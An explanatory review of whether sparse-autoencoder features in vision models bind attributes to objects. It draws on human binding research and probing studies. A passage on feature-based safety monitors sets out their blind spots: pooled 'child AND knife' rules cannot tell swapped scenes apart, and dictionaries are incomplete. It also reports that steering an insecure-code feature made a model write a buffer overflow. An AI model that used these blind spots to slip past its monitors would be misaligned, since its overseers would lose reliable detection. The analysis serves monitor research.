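# Do dictionary features in vision models bind attributes to objects the way monitors assume?

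## Dictionary features and what a monitor needs from them

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each activation vector of the larger model as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands or millions. People then name each direction, for example "red", "knife" or "child", based on what activates it. A dictionary feature is one such direction together with its activation. Readable names make these features appealing for safety monitoring, because a program can check which features are active and raise a flag when a bad combination appears.

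A picture usually contains several objects, each with its own attributes, and a list of active features may not record which attribute goes with which object. Keeping track of that is called binding. People tend to confuse three questions about it: whether the model holds the binding information, whether the SAE preserves it, and whether the monitor reads it.

### What the tokens hold

Most of the image models in this literature are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted the transformer from language processing to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches, each $P$ pixels on a side (196 patches for a 224-pixel square image and 16-pixel patches). A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the smallest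 of the original models), and the model adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The resulting vectors, called patch tokens, pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention gives every token a weighted mix of information from all the tokens, and a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. The design includes no definition of an object, and the model has to learn even which patches are neighbours, because the position vectors start out without that information.

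The model processes one extra vector alongside the patches. It starts as a learned constant that doesn't correspond to any part of the image, gathers information from the patches through attention, and ends up representing the whole image. Papers call it [CLS], for "class", but "summary token" is plainer. According to Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, most pre-training methods apply their loss to the summary token alone, so good patch tokens are a by-product. Others, including the one used to train Meta's widely used image model DINOv2, apply a separate loss to each kind of token.

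A patch token usually describes its own square of the image, but it can also carry information from elsewhere in the image. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) followed DINOv2's large version layer by layer on 100 photographs, focusing on background patches that end up receiving more of the summary token's attention than any foreground patch. Those patches began attending heavily to the summary token around layer 13, and by layer 15 it took 40% of their attention. A couple of layers later, their vectors grew abnormally long. Blocking all patches from attending to the summary token cut the average length of the abnormal vectors by 76%, which is good evidence that this attention causes much of the problem. A patch of blank wall can therefore carry the information that there is a dog in the picture, and a "dog" feature active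 at that patch doesn't show where the dog is.

A vision-language model passes patch tokens to a language model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, does this: a small network converts the vision transformer's output vectors into the language model's format, and the language model processes them like word vectors. Models usually compress the patch vectors on the way. Gemma 3, Google's open model, cuts an 896-pixel square image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), so each token covers a square 56 pixels wide. The newer Qwen3-VL merges each 2×2 block of patch vectors into one token. It also takes vectors from three depths of the vision transformer and adds them into the first three layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL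 Technical Report* (2025). An SAE that reads only one layer of such a vision transformer therefore misses part of what the language model receives.

Token boundaries also don't follow object boundaries. In *ResVision* (2026), the AllSpark Team tested the effects of this on Qwen3.8, whose visual tokens each cover 32×32 pixels. When three small shapes were spread over two tokens, the token boundary cut the middle shape in half, and its features became 57% less distinct from those of its neighbours. In another test, the team put between 6 and 20 shapes into a strip of ten tokens. A linear classifier always recovered the correct count from the visual tokens. The language model did well when there were fewer shapes than tokens, but was wrong in every tested case with more. A wrong answer from a model is therefore weak evidence that its vision lost the information.

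### From activations to named features

The linear representation hypothesis is the reason to expect a dictionary of directions to work. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the current version to Elhage and colleagues in 2022: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." A concept has a fixed direction $\phi$, and the projection $\phi^\top x$ measures how much of the concept is in an activation vector $x$. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) pairs this with a second hypothesis, superposition. Under superposition, a network gives concepts directions that are almost at right angles, so it can fit in more concepts than it has dimensions, which is why the dictionaries are so large.

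Researchers disagree about how literally to take the hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all concepts are best represented by directions, from weaker ones, and calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) separates some claims that are often made together. A linear classifier may separate pictures with knives from pictures without them even though there is no consistent "knife" direction that one could use to add a knife. Another property is additivity, where the vectors for the parts add up to the vector for the whole, although the sum does not preserve how the parts were grouped.

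The SAE itself is simple. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, apply the standard form to patch tokens, one at a time:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

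Here $x$ is the activation vector of one token at one layer, and it has $d$ entries. The first line is the encoder. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets with $n$ and $d$ entries, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result $f(x)$ is the sparse code, which has $n$ entries, nearly all of them zero. Its $i$-th entry is the activation of feature $i$. The second line is the decoder. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ adds the squared reconstruction error to the sum of the activations, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favors few active features. For CLIP, an image model that learned from captioned pictures, Stevens and colleagues used $n = 24{,}576$, where $d = 768$.

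*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of SAE. One of them, the TopK SAE, keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero. The variants share the same basic training goal, which is to copy one vector accurately with few active features. The loss has no term for objects, pairs of objects, or the content of the next patch.

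The choice of input vector affects whether the codes preserve location. Stevens and colleagues feed in patch tokens and get one code per patch. Olson and colleagues feed in the summary token of an image model and get one code per image, with no locations in it. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, used summary tokens for most of their CLIP measurements and patch-level vectors for their steering experiments. A monitor that uses patch codes still has to combine them into one verdict on the image. The simple way is pooling, which takes each feature's maximum or mean over all the patches and so discards the locations too.

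Training produces features that are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers run a large image collection through the model, sort the images (or patches) by how strongly they activate the feature, and look at the top results. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responds to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. "Brazil" seems a fair name for it. They then searched DINOv2's dictionary for a counterpart and found a feature that also fired on their Brazilian pictures, but its top images in the ImageNet collection were of lamps.

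Pach and colleagues gave the naming step better support by scoring how alike a feature's most activating images are. They showed people pairs of image sets and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The answers matched the score 82.8% of the time, ranging from 57% for pairs with nearly equal scores to 100% for pairs with scores far apart. So the top images of a high-scoring feature share a theme that people can see. But the score describes whole images, mainly those with strong activations, and doesn't measure where in the image the feature is active or whether it activates for every knife.

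### Why monitors became interesting

Much of the appeal of monitoring with features comes from Templeton and colleagues' work at Anthropic. They trained three SAEs, the largest with about 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model that also accepts images. The SAE training data was text only. Many features nevertheless responded to pictures of the same thing: the one for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on text about the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it. (Finding features by way of an image took some filtering, because one group of features came on strongly for many images regardless of content. The researchers got rid of these by discarding whatever was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift.)

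Some features looked relevant to safety, including ones for deception, bias, biological weapons and insecure code. The insecure-code feature was also active on images of people getting past security measures. A feature for software backdoors was active on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside, even though the feature was learned from text. Raising a feature's activation could also change the model's behaviour. When the insecure-code feature was held at five times its observed maximum, the model wrote a buffer overflow into a program that it otherwise wrote correctly.

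The researchers write that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", and they warn that knowing about lies is different from lying. To check specificity, whether the concept is present when the feature is active, they had another model grade about a thousand activations for each of a few features. Strong activations scored well and weak ones scored worse. They found it much harder to measure sensitivity, whether the feature is active when the concept is present. A monitor needs sensitivity at least as much as specificity, because it will miss the concept if the feature stays inactive. The dictionary was also incomplete: Claude could list every London borough, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them.

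### The knife and the toy

Suppose one picture shows an adult holding a knife beside a child holding a toy, and a second shows the adult holding the toy and the child holding the knife. Both pictures contain the same four things, but only the second calls for alarm. Two scenes related in this way are called a swap pair.

A designer who wants to catch the second scene might write the rule "child AND knife". Let $c_p$ be the activation of the "child" feature at patch $p$, and $k_q$ the activation of the "knife" feature at patch $q$. With maximum pooling and thresholds $t_c$ and $t_k$, the rule raises a flag when

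$$\max_p c_p > t_c \quad \text{and} \quad \max_q k_q > t_k.$$

The designer wants to know whether a child is holding a knife. The formula establishes only that two features are active, possibly in different places. Inferring from this that a child is holding a knife takes two steps, each of which depends on an assumption.

The first step, from features to objects, requires each feature to be active on the object it is named after and inactive otherwise. A "child" feature, for example, should be active on the child when there is one and inactive when there isn't. The lamp feature would fail this requirement under the name "Brazil". A "child" feature that responds to faces but not hands would meet it only partly. Dictionaries do sometimes split one object across several features in this way, which is known as fragmentation. The plain AND rule can still work with some fragmentation, since it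 needs only one active patch on the child.

The second step infers a relation between two objects from their presence, which is valid only if features that are active together belong together. In the first picture they don't, so the flag is wrong even if both features are accurate. If the features track only the presence of children and knives, the pooled values are the same for both pictures, and any rule or classifier that uses only those values must give both the same verdict, whatever its thresholds. People make a related mistake, called an illusory conjunction, when they see a scene too briefly and attribute one shape's colour to another.

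A rule that joins features with AND depends on both conditions, even if no researcher has claimed either. This is also true outside vision. Templeton and colleagues remark that a dictionary with no feature for New York City could still specify it through two others, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". That works for a text about one place, but a text about a train journey from Albany to Chicago could activate both features without mentioning New York City.

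The obvious fix is to keep the locations and require "child" and "knife" to appear on the same patch or on neighbouring ones. The monitor then depends somewhat less on the second condition and more on the first, because the "child" feature has to extend to the child's hand. The fix also requires each patch token to describe its own patch, which background tokens in DINOv2 do not reliably do. If the adult and the child stand close together in a small picture, both hands may fall inside a single 56-pixel token.

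The second condition is also easy to overlook in testing. In a photograph of one person and one object, the two features nearly always belong together, so a monitor can score well on thousands of such photographs without being able to tell who is holding the knife.

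## How human vision keeps an object's attributes together

Psychologists were studying the binding problem in people decades before anyone trained a vision transformer. *Perceived Quality and Number of Illusorily Combined Visual Features* (Hann, 1994) illustrates it with a small white cup on a square brown table. If the visual system analyses colour, size and shape separately, it needs some way to work out that the cup is white and the table is brown.

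*Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) distinguishes two errors people make when they report what they saw. Someone who sees a blue X as red has made a feature error. Someone who looks at a red X and a green O but reports a green X and a red O has made a conjunction error. Every attribute in that report was in the display, but the pairings are wrong, so the displayed scene and the reported scene form a swap pair.

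### Feature integration theory

The best-known account of how people avoid conjunction errors comes from Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*. Treisman, in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*, later filled in some of the machinery. Together they describe these steps:

1. The visual system registers simple features, such as red or vertical, automatically and over the whole visual field at once. Colour, orientation and direction of movement each have their own maps.
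2. Attention selects a location. It does this through a master map of locations, to which all the feature maps connect.
3. Attention retrieves whatever features are present at that location and joins them into one object.
4. The joined features enter a temporary representation of the object, and the visual system compares this with stored descriptions in order to recognise it.

Without attention, the theory says, features are "free floating", and the visual system may join them at random or according to what it expects.

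The theory makes a prediction about searching. Finding something blue should take about as long among thirty letters as among five, because the colour maps cover the whole display at once. Finding a green T among green Xs and brown Ts should take longer with every added letter, because only attention can establish that one letter is both green and a T. If each check takes $s$ milliseconds and the search stops when it succeeds, the average times for $n$ letters are

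$$T_{\text{present}}(n) = a + s\,\frac{n+1}{2}, \qquad T_{\text{absent}}(n) = a + s\,n,$$

where $a$ covers everything other than checking. The slope with a target present should be half the slope without one.

Treisman and Gelade had six people search for a green T in displays of 1, 5, 15 and 30 letters. Each extra letter added 28.7 milliseconds to the search when the green T was there and 67.1 when it wasn't, a ratio of 0.43. When the same people looked for either a blue letter or an S, each extra letter added only 3.1 milliseconds to the time they took to find it. Based on the fitted lines, people took about 1.26 seconds to find the green T among 30 letters and 0.54 seconds to find the blue letter or S. There was no such gap with a single letter on the card, so recognising a green T isn't hard in itself.

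Difficulty alone doesn't explain the result either. In another experiment, people looked for a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones. They took longer than people looking for coloured letters, but their times didn't rise in a straight line with the number of ellipses. Practice didn't help much. Two volunteers did 1,664 trials of the green T search, and their times still rose in a straight line. Treisman and Gelade had wondered whether practice would produce a dedicated "green T" detector, which would be a conjunctive feature in this report's terms, but they saw no sign of one.

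Treisman and Gelade argue that this search is slow because attention works by location and can't focus on many scattered places while excluding the places between them. On their account, the visual system can't pick out everything green in one step and then look for a T in that set, which would be faster. A program that reads patch codes doesn't have this limit, since it can test "green AND T" at every patch at once.

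The search evidence has weakened somewhat since 1980. Treisman reports that Ken Nakayama found much faster conjunction searches, and she confirmed that some combinations are easy to find when the features are very distinct. Both suspected that people were ruling out whole groups of items, such as everything moving sideways, without joining any features. So people don't always check items one by one when they search for a conjunction target.

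The experiments on location are more relevant to monitors. Treisman and Gelade briefly showed people two rows of six coloured letters and asked which of two targets was present and where. In one condition, the target had a unique feature (the colour orange or the shape H). In the other, only its combination of features was unique, such as a pink X among pink Os and blue Xs. When people placed the target far from its true position, they still identified it 68% of the time in the feature condition, but only 50% of the time in the combination condition, which is the rate expected from guessing. In a second experiment, which used the same exposure times for both conditions, the figures were 75% and 45%.

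People can know that a display contains orange without knowing where. Treisman describes the early feature maps as giving a pooled response along the lines of "Yes, there is some red there". A monitor that uses maximum pooling over patches gets much the same information.

### Illusory conjunctions

If people need attention to bind features to objects, overloading their attention should make them combine features wrongly. Treisman and Schmidt tested this in 1982. They flashed a row of three coloured letters with a black digit at each end, for about 200 milliseconds in the version Treisman describes. People had to report the digits first, which used up their attention, and then any letters they had seen, along with the letters' colours. On about a third of trials they paired a colour with the wrong letter, an error called an illusory conjunction. They did this nearly as often as they reported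 a correct pair.

That figure includes some plain misperception, since someone may see a green N as red without taking the red from another letter. Prinzmetal describes a search version of the experiment that separates this error from wrongly combining the features of different letters. If the target is a red N, a conjunction display might contain a green N, a red X and a blue S, so the target's colour and shape are both present but on different letters. A feature display might contain a green N, a brown X and a blue S, with no red. The experiment used five colours, so a person who misjudged the N's green had four wrong colours to choose from, two elsewhere in the display and two absent. Misperception alone should therefore cause false alarms equally often in both displays.

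People wrongly reported the target in 35% of conjunction displays and 22% of feature displays, and found it in 68% of the displays that did contain it. Only the 13-point difference suggests wrong joining, so binding errors in this task are closer to one trial in eight than one in three. The difference could also arise if people counted how many of the target's features were present without joining them. Treisman and Schmidt checked this with a task in which people judged whether any two of five coloured letters were identical. The number of possible wrong pairings predicted false matches even after allowing for the total number of shared features.

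Parts of shapes recombine too. Treisman showed people displays of S's and diagonal lines and asked them to look for a dollar sign. They often reported one that wasn't there, and did so just as often when the diagonals were sides of triangles. In a study by Kolinsky that Treisman cites, young children saw illusory dollar signs when the lines were separate but not when they were part of triangles, perhaps because the children didn't break the triangles into lines.

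Prinzmetal tested which features are likely to join. His displays had two lines of circles, and in some displays one circle held a vertical bar and another held a horizontal bar. Twelve people said whether they saw a plus. He kept the positions of the bars fixed and changed only how the circles grouped. People reported an illusory plus 22% of the time when the bars fell in the same group of circles and 15% when they fell in different groups. With two parallel bars, which can't make a plus, the rates were 7% and 5%. Distance alone therefore doesn't determine which features join, and features within one perceived group are more likely to do so, correctly or incorrectly.

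Hann's results are harder to fit into the theory. If a vertical and a horizontal line merge into an illusory plus, people should count one fewer item. Hann asked people to count the items after the search and found no such drop on trials with illusory pluses. People were also less confident about illusory pluses than about real ones. Perhaps the lines stayed registered at their own locations, while a second record of "vertical" and "horizontal" without their locations led people to report a plus. Hann considers a dual code of this kind.

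The errors have turned up in many tasks and laboratories, but whether lack of attention causes them is open to question as well. *Illusory conjunctions*, a later attempt to repeat the work more cleanly, points out that Treisman and Schmidt's attention conditions also differed in exposure time, how predictable the locations were and how soon people reported.

People hardly notice such errors in everyday life. Treisman and Gelade suggest that people rely on expectation when attention is missing, so nobody sees "a blue sun in a yellow sky". In a familiar scene, people need only check that the expected features are present, not how they are combined.

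### A patient with Balint's syndrome

A patient known as RM provides evidence that people can mix up objects' attributes even when they aren't short of time, which experiments with brief flashes can't show. Two strokes had damaged his posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in spatial processing, on both sides of the brain. This left him with Balint's syndrome, which makes it very difficult to see more than one object at once and to judge where things are. Stacia Friedman-Hill, Lynn Robertson and Anne Treisman reported on him in *Science* in 1995.

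RM could read letters and name colours, but when he was shown a red X and a yellow O, he said he saw a yellow X, according to UC Davis' *Patient Reveals Clues to How Brain 'Binds' Images Together*. He told the researchers that "the color is floating off to one side". In tests with two coloured letters, he made such errors on 23% of trials, even when he had up to ten seconds to look.

*A world unglued*, a review of simultanagnosia (the inability to see several objects at once), adds that RM was very poor at saying where an item was on a screen, in absolute terms or relative to another item. Feature integration theory predicts this if location joins features together. But the damage affected both his attention and his sense of space, so his case can't show which of them binding depends on.

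RM's brain may also have held more binding information than he could report. Ewa Wojciulik and Nancy Kanwisher's 1998 paper, *Implicit but Not Explicit Feature Binding in a Balint's Patient*, reports that RM did badly when he had to say which of two words was coloured. But in a task based on interference between colours and colour words, his responses still depended on which word was coloured. His failure to report a pairing is therefore weak evidence that the pairing was missing.

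### Object files and visual indexes

People still see an object as the same object when it moves, turns or changes colour. Daniel Kahneman, Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed in *The Reviewing of Object Files* (1992) that the visual system opens a temporary record for each object, called an object file, and updates it as the object changes. In Treisman's example, a frog turns into a prince. All its attributes change, but an onlooker would see one character transformed.

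Their preview experiment tests whether such records follow objects. Two empty squares appear on a screen, a letter flashes in each, and the squares move. A single letter then appears in one of the squares, and the person names it as fast as possible. Treisman reports that people were about 30 milliseconds faster when the same letter had appeared earlier in the same square. A letter that had appeared in the other square gave no advantage, even though the researchers had matched the distance and the delay, so having seen the letter recently can't explain this small gain. The earlier letter seems to have stayed attached to its square as the square moved.

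An object file needs some way to stay with its object. Zenon Pylyshyn proposed visual indexes, which work like a pointing finger: an index sticks to a thing in the scene and makes it possible to ask about that thing, without recording what colour or shape it is. In *Tracking Multiple Independent Targets* (1988), Pylyshyn and Ron Storm had people follow up to five of ten identical objects moving at random. The objects looked the same, so no list of attributes could tell the targets from the rest. People reached 87% accuracy in conditions where, on generous assumptions, a single spotlight of attention jumping between targets would have managed about 40%. This suggests that the visual system can pick out several objects before it has worked out their attributes. (Vision-language models seem to have position-based indexes that do a similar job.)

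### Swap errors in memory

Treisman and Gelade expected that features people had joined correctly could become separated again in memory. In a common test, people see a few coloured squares, which then disappear. They are shown where one of the squares was and pick its colour on a colour wheel. Some answers are slightly off and some look like guesses. Others are close to the colour of a different square, and psychologists call these swap errors.

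Paul Bays, Raquel Catalao and Masud Husain (2009), in *The Precision of Visual Working Memory Is Set by Allocation of a Shared Resource*, estimated how common each kind is by fitting a mixture to all the answers:

$$p(\hat c) = (1-\gamma-\beta)\,\phi_\sigma(\hat c - c) + \frac{\gamma}{2\pi} + \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi_\sigma(\hat c - c_i).$$

Here $\hat c$ is the reported colour as an angle on the wheel, $c$ is the correct colour and $c_1,\dots,c_m$ are the colours of the other squares. The bell-shaped curve $\phi_\sigma$ describes the imprecision of memory, $\gamma$ is the share of random guesses and $\beta$ is the share of swaps. A researcher who left out the last term would count swaps as guesses and conclude that people had forgotten colours they actually remembered.

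The estimate of $\beta$ still needs care, because some answers that look like swaps may be informed guesses. A person who has forgotten which colour was at the marked place may deliberately choose one they remember from the display. Researchers also disagree about when attention acts. Gayet and Aydemir (2025) ask whether it joins features while people take in the display or keeps them joined afterwards.

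### Is there a binding problem at all?

Some researchers think the binding problem comes from a mistaken picture of the brain. Vincent Di Lollo's *The Feature-Binding Problem Is an Ill-Posed Problem* (2012) argues that the problem assumes separate modules for colour, shape and motion, but many visual neurons respond to several of these at once. If the brain never separates the attributes, it doesn't have to put them back together. Steven Scholte and Edward de Haan's *Beyond Binding* (2025) goes further and treats the problem as a product of the modular theory. They draw partly on deep neural networks, which recognise objects with distributed codes and have no module for colour.

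Treisman had noticed part of this difficulty. Many single neurons respond to combinations of motion and orientation, while colour and motion seem to take different pathways. Yet people find colour-motion combinations fairly easily and struggle with combinations involving orientation. She argued that the modules in her theory are separate in function but need not be separate in anatomy, which makes the theory harder to refute with recordings from neurons.

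A stronger reply is that joint coding may have limits. A neuron that responds to red vertical edges in a small part of the visual field does indicate which colour goes with which orientation there. If its field covers two objects, its response may no longer tell them apart. With ten values on each of four dimensions, 40 detectors would cover the single features, but a separate detector for every full combination would require 10,000, and the visual system would need them at every location. Distributed codes can need far fewer neurons, so the count doesn't refute the sceptics, but they still have to explain RM's yellow X.

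*Feature Binding and Object Perception* makes a philosophical objection, arguing that we can explain why people are aware of unified objects without solving a feature-binding problem. That may be right, but we can still ask whether a representation differs between a red X with a yellow O and a yellow X with a red O, and whether whatever reads the representation uses that difference. Neither question requires a view on awareness or modules.

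The sceptics' account fits a vision transformer fairly well, since one patch token can carry colour, shape and position together. But even if they are right about brains, a monitor that reads an SAE's features one by one has the modular design they object to.

### Four abilities

These experiments separate abilities that normal vision uses together. People can detect that an attribute, such as orange, or an item, such as a knife, is somewhere in view even when they badly misjudge its location. Assigning an attribute to an object is harder, and RM often failed to do this with letters and colours he could name.

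Grouping the parts of an object is different again. It means treating a face and a hand as parts of the same child, whatever the child is holding. Grouping can work while assignment fails, because people shown Prinzmetal's circles joined the wrong lines more often within a group. *The structure of illusory conjunctions reveals hierarchical binding of multipart objects* reports that binding has levels in an object with several parts. For instance, red has to be bound to the handle, and the handle to the knife.

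The last ability is keeping attributes assigned to the right object as it moves or changes. The preview experiment shows that people can do this, and swap errors may show them failing after the objects have been out of sight for about a second. Someone who correctly sees that the adult is holding the knife can still lose track of who has it when the adult hands it to the child. A test with single photographs would not reveal that failure, because it happens between one moment and the next.

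## How much binding information vision transformers carry

A monitor can detect binding information only if the model has it. To check, researchers train probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input while the model stays fixed. If a probe's predictions about new pictures are correct, the activations must contain the predicted information in some form. Konrad Kording's group at the University of Pennsylvania has used probes to study grouping the parts of an object and assigning attributes to it, two of the abilities that human vision combines.

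### Do two patches belong to the same object?

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to tell whether two patches of a photograph lie on the same object. The photographs come from ADE20K, a collection that includes outlines of the objects. If $x$ and $y$ are the token vectors of the two patches at one layer, the probes compute

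$$\begin{aligned}
\text{linear:}\quad & \sigma(w^\top x + w^\top y + b)\\
\text{diagonal:}\quad & \sigma(x^\top D\,y + b)\\
\text{quadratic:}\quad & \sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\,y + b)\\
\text{pointwise:}\quad & p^\top q, \quad p=\mathrm{softmax}(W_c x+b),\; q=\mathrm{softmax}(W_c y+b)
\end{aligned}$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. The linear probe adds up one score per patch. The diagonal probe multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, so it works only if single entries carry the signal. The quadratic probe multiplies combinations of entries. The pointwise probe sorts each patch into a class (or an object identity) before comparing the two.

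A linear probe on the sum of two token vectors can fail to detect that two patches belong to the same object, even when the vectors carry that information. Suppose one direction in the token vectors has the value +1 on the patches of one car and −1 on those of another. Two patches of the same car then add up to +2 or −2, and two patches of different cars add up to 0. The linear probe's output only rises or only falls with the sum, so it can't be higher at both +2 and −2 than at 0. The quadratic probe can separate the two cases using the product, which is +1 for the same car and −1 for different cars. Attention also compares tokens by multiplying them, so a vision transformer could use a signal in this form.

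The quadratic probe did best from the middle layers on. It reached 90.2% accuracy on the large version of DINOv2, about three quarters of the way through the network. Always answering "different" gives 72.6%, because most pairs lie on different objects, so the probe makes nearly two thirds fewer errors than that baseline. A single threshold on the distance between the two vectors gives 77.2%. The probe reached between 86.7% and 88.8% on the other DINOv2 sizes, 84.2% on a model trained on ImageNet's class labels, and 82.9% on CLIP. It did worst on MAE, a model that learns by filling in hidden patches, at 76.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that grouping depends on how a model was trained, and that the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

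### A feature part and a binding part

To separate grouping from everything else in a token, Li and colleagues assume that its vector is a sum,

$$h(x_t) = f(x_t, c) + b(x_t).$$

The feature part $f$ covers the patch's own attributes, such as texture and shape, given the rest of the image $c$. The binding part $b$ covers which other tokens the patch belongs with. If a picture contains two identical cars, matching patches, such as the two left headlights, should have nearly equal feature parts, so the difference between their token vectors should be mostly a difference in binding. With four identical red cars, the token differences between car A and each of cars B, C and D formed three cleanly separate clusters in just three dimensions.

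That result is weaker evidence of binding than it looks. All of car B's patches lie at the same offset from car A's, so tokens that recorded only their own coordinates could produce the same clusters. Li and colleagues prove that identical patches can differ after attention only because of their position vectors, and they assign such differences to the binding part of their split, so what they call "binding" includes a good deal of location information.

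Another test picture contained two identical red cars, a red car of a different make and a red boat. The probe became better at telling individual cars apart up to the middle layers. In later layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars together, and the tokens' coordinates became harder to decode. An SAE trained on tokens from these later layers may therefore start from vectors that have partly merged the two identical cars.

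Li and colleagues then altered the binding part at layer 18 of 24 and retrained simple segmentation classifiers on the results. Shuffling the binding parts among an image's patches lowered the overlap between predicted and true regions from 44.1% to 39.2% for object classes, and from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects. It also raised DINO's training loss from 0.618 to 0.675. In the opposite test, they used the true outlines to replace each patch's binding part with the average for its object. Overlap for individual objects rose to 37.0%. Overlap for classes peaked at 44.9% with a half-and-half mixture and fell to 43.6% with full replacement.

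The direction of these changes is consistent with the model benefiting from the signal. But extracting $b$ relies on the trained probe, which may let ordinary features through, and shuffling those would also do damage. Shuffling another component of the same size would help distinguish between these two explanations. Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

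### What the same-object probe picks up

Patches from one object tend to lie near each other, so high accuracy may reflect little more than closeness. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probability of a "same object" answer depends on the distance $d$ between two patches that really do share an object. A falling curve with a floor fits well:

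$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on the COCO photograph collection, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 beyond fifteen patches. The length scale $\lambda$ was about 5.5 patches, though Singal warns that it shifts with the probe and the binning. On ADE20K, accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more. The probe also had more trouble separating two objects of the same class, such as two children, than two of different classes, such as a child and a dog. The gap was 12 to 13 percentage points, even after Singal matched the pairs for distance or size.

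*I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) looked for visual cues behind the grouping. Its pictures contained two identical blobs, so differences in colour or texture couldn't help. Rotating or rearranging the patches so that the outlines no longer joined up reduced the probe's accuracy, but it stayed far above the 50.1% baseline. So continuous contours help, as do other cues such as closeness. The paper also identifies attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) that respond to continuous contours. Disabling the five strongest often reduced the probe's accuracy more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones.

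*Objects as Addresses* (Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2026) provides the strictest test. It compared patches only within one category, such as zebra with zebra, and balanced same-animal and different-animal pairs at every distance and direction. Results are given as AUC, the chance that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, where 0.5 is guessing. Closeness alone scored 0.79 before the balancing and fell to chance after it. On the balanced pairs, similarity between token vectors scored only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight models. Comparisons inside selected attention heads did better, with the best one in each model scoring 0.62 to 0.81.

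In these heads, patches of the same object draw information from the same region of the image. The head and leg of one zebra do so even though they look different, while pixel-identical copies of a zebra draw from separate regions. When Sabri and colleagues moved one copy, its region moved with it. MAE has such heads too, and its best one scored 0.81 on held-out photographs, level with the best DINO model. MAE's poor result with the same-object probe, which Li and colleagues got from a larger MAE, therefore doesn't show that it can't distinguish objects. Sabri and colleagues' low figures for token vectors don't contradict the 90.2%, because they didn't train a probe. The low figures do suggest that some of the grouping is easier to find in the attention pattern, which isn't part of the input to an SAE trained on token vectors.

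### Grouping is not assignment

Even a perfect same-object probe would not show who has the knife in the pictures of the knife and the toy. It would correctly classify the knife and the hand holding it as different objects, whether the hand is the adult's or the child's.

The probe also doesn't test for attribute information. Tartaglini and Lepori's blobs were identical, so a probe could separate them without knowing what either looked like. Conversely, a token from the middle of a red square may contain both "red" and "square" even if nothing links it to the square's other patches. Good grouping helps a monitor identify which person is wearing red only if the tokens in each group also carry the attributes.

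### Binding information in bits

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure assignment directly. Their definition starts from two lists. The feature code $F$ records which attributes occur anywhere in a scene, and the object code $O$ records which combinations occur. With two colours and two shapes, both codes have four entries:

| Scene | Feature code (red, blue, square, circle) | Object code (red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle) |
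|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The scenes form a swap pair, and only the object code differs. Binding information is what a representation $Z$ reveals about the object code,

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z),$$

where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the object code in bits, and $H(O \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $Z$.

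This quantity also counts information about which attributes are present. Suppose every scene contains two different objects from the four above, and all six possible scenes are equally likely. The uncertainty is $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits. Four of the scenes have a unique feature code (two red objects leave out blue, for instance), so a list of attributes identifies them. Only the swap pair stays ambiguous. It occurs a third of the time and leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the list provides an average of 2.25 of the 2.58 bits, or 87%, without distinguishing the two scenes in which binding matters.

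Huang and colleagues therefore also define a version conditioned on the feature code:

$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z).$$

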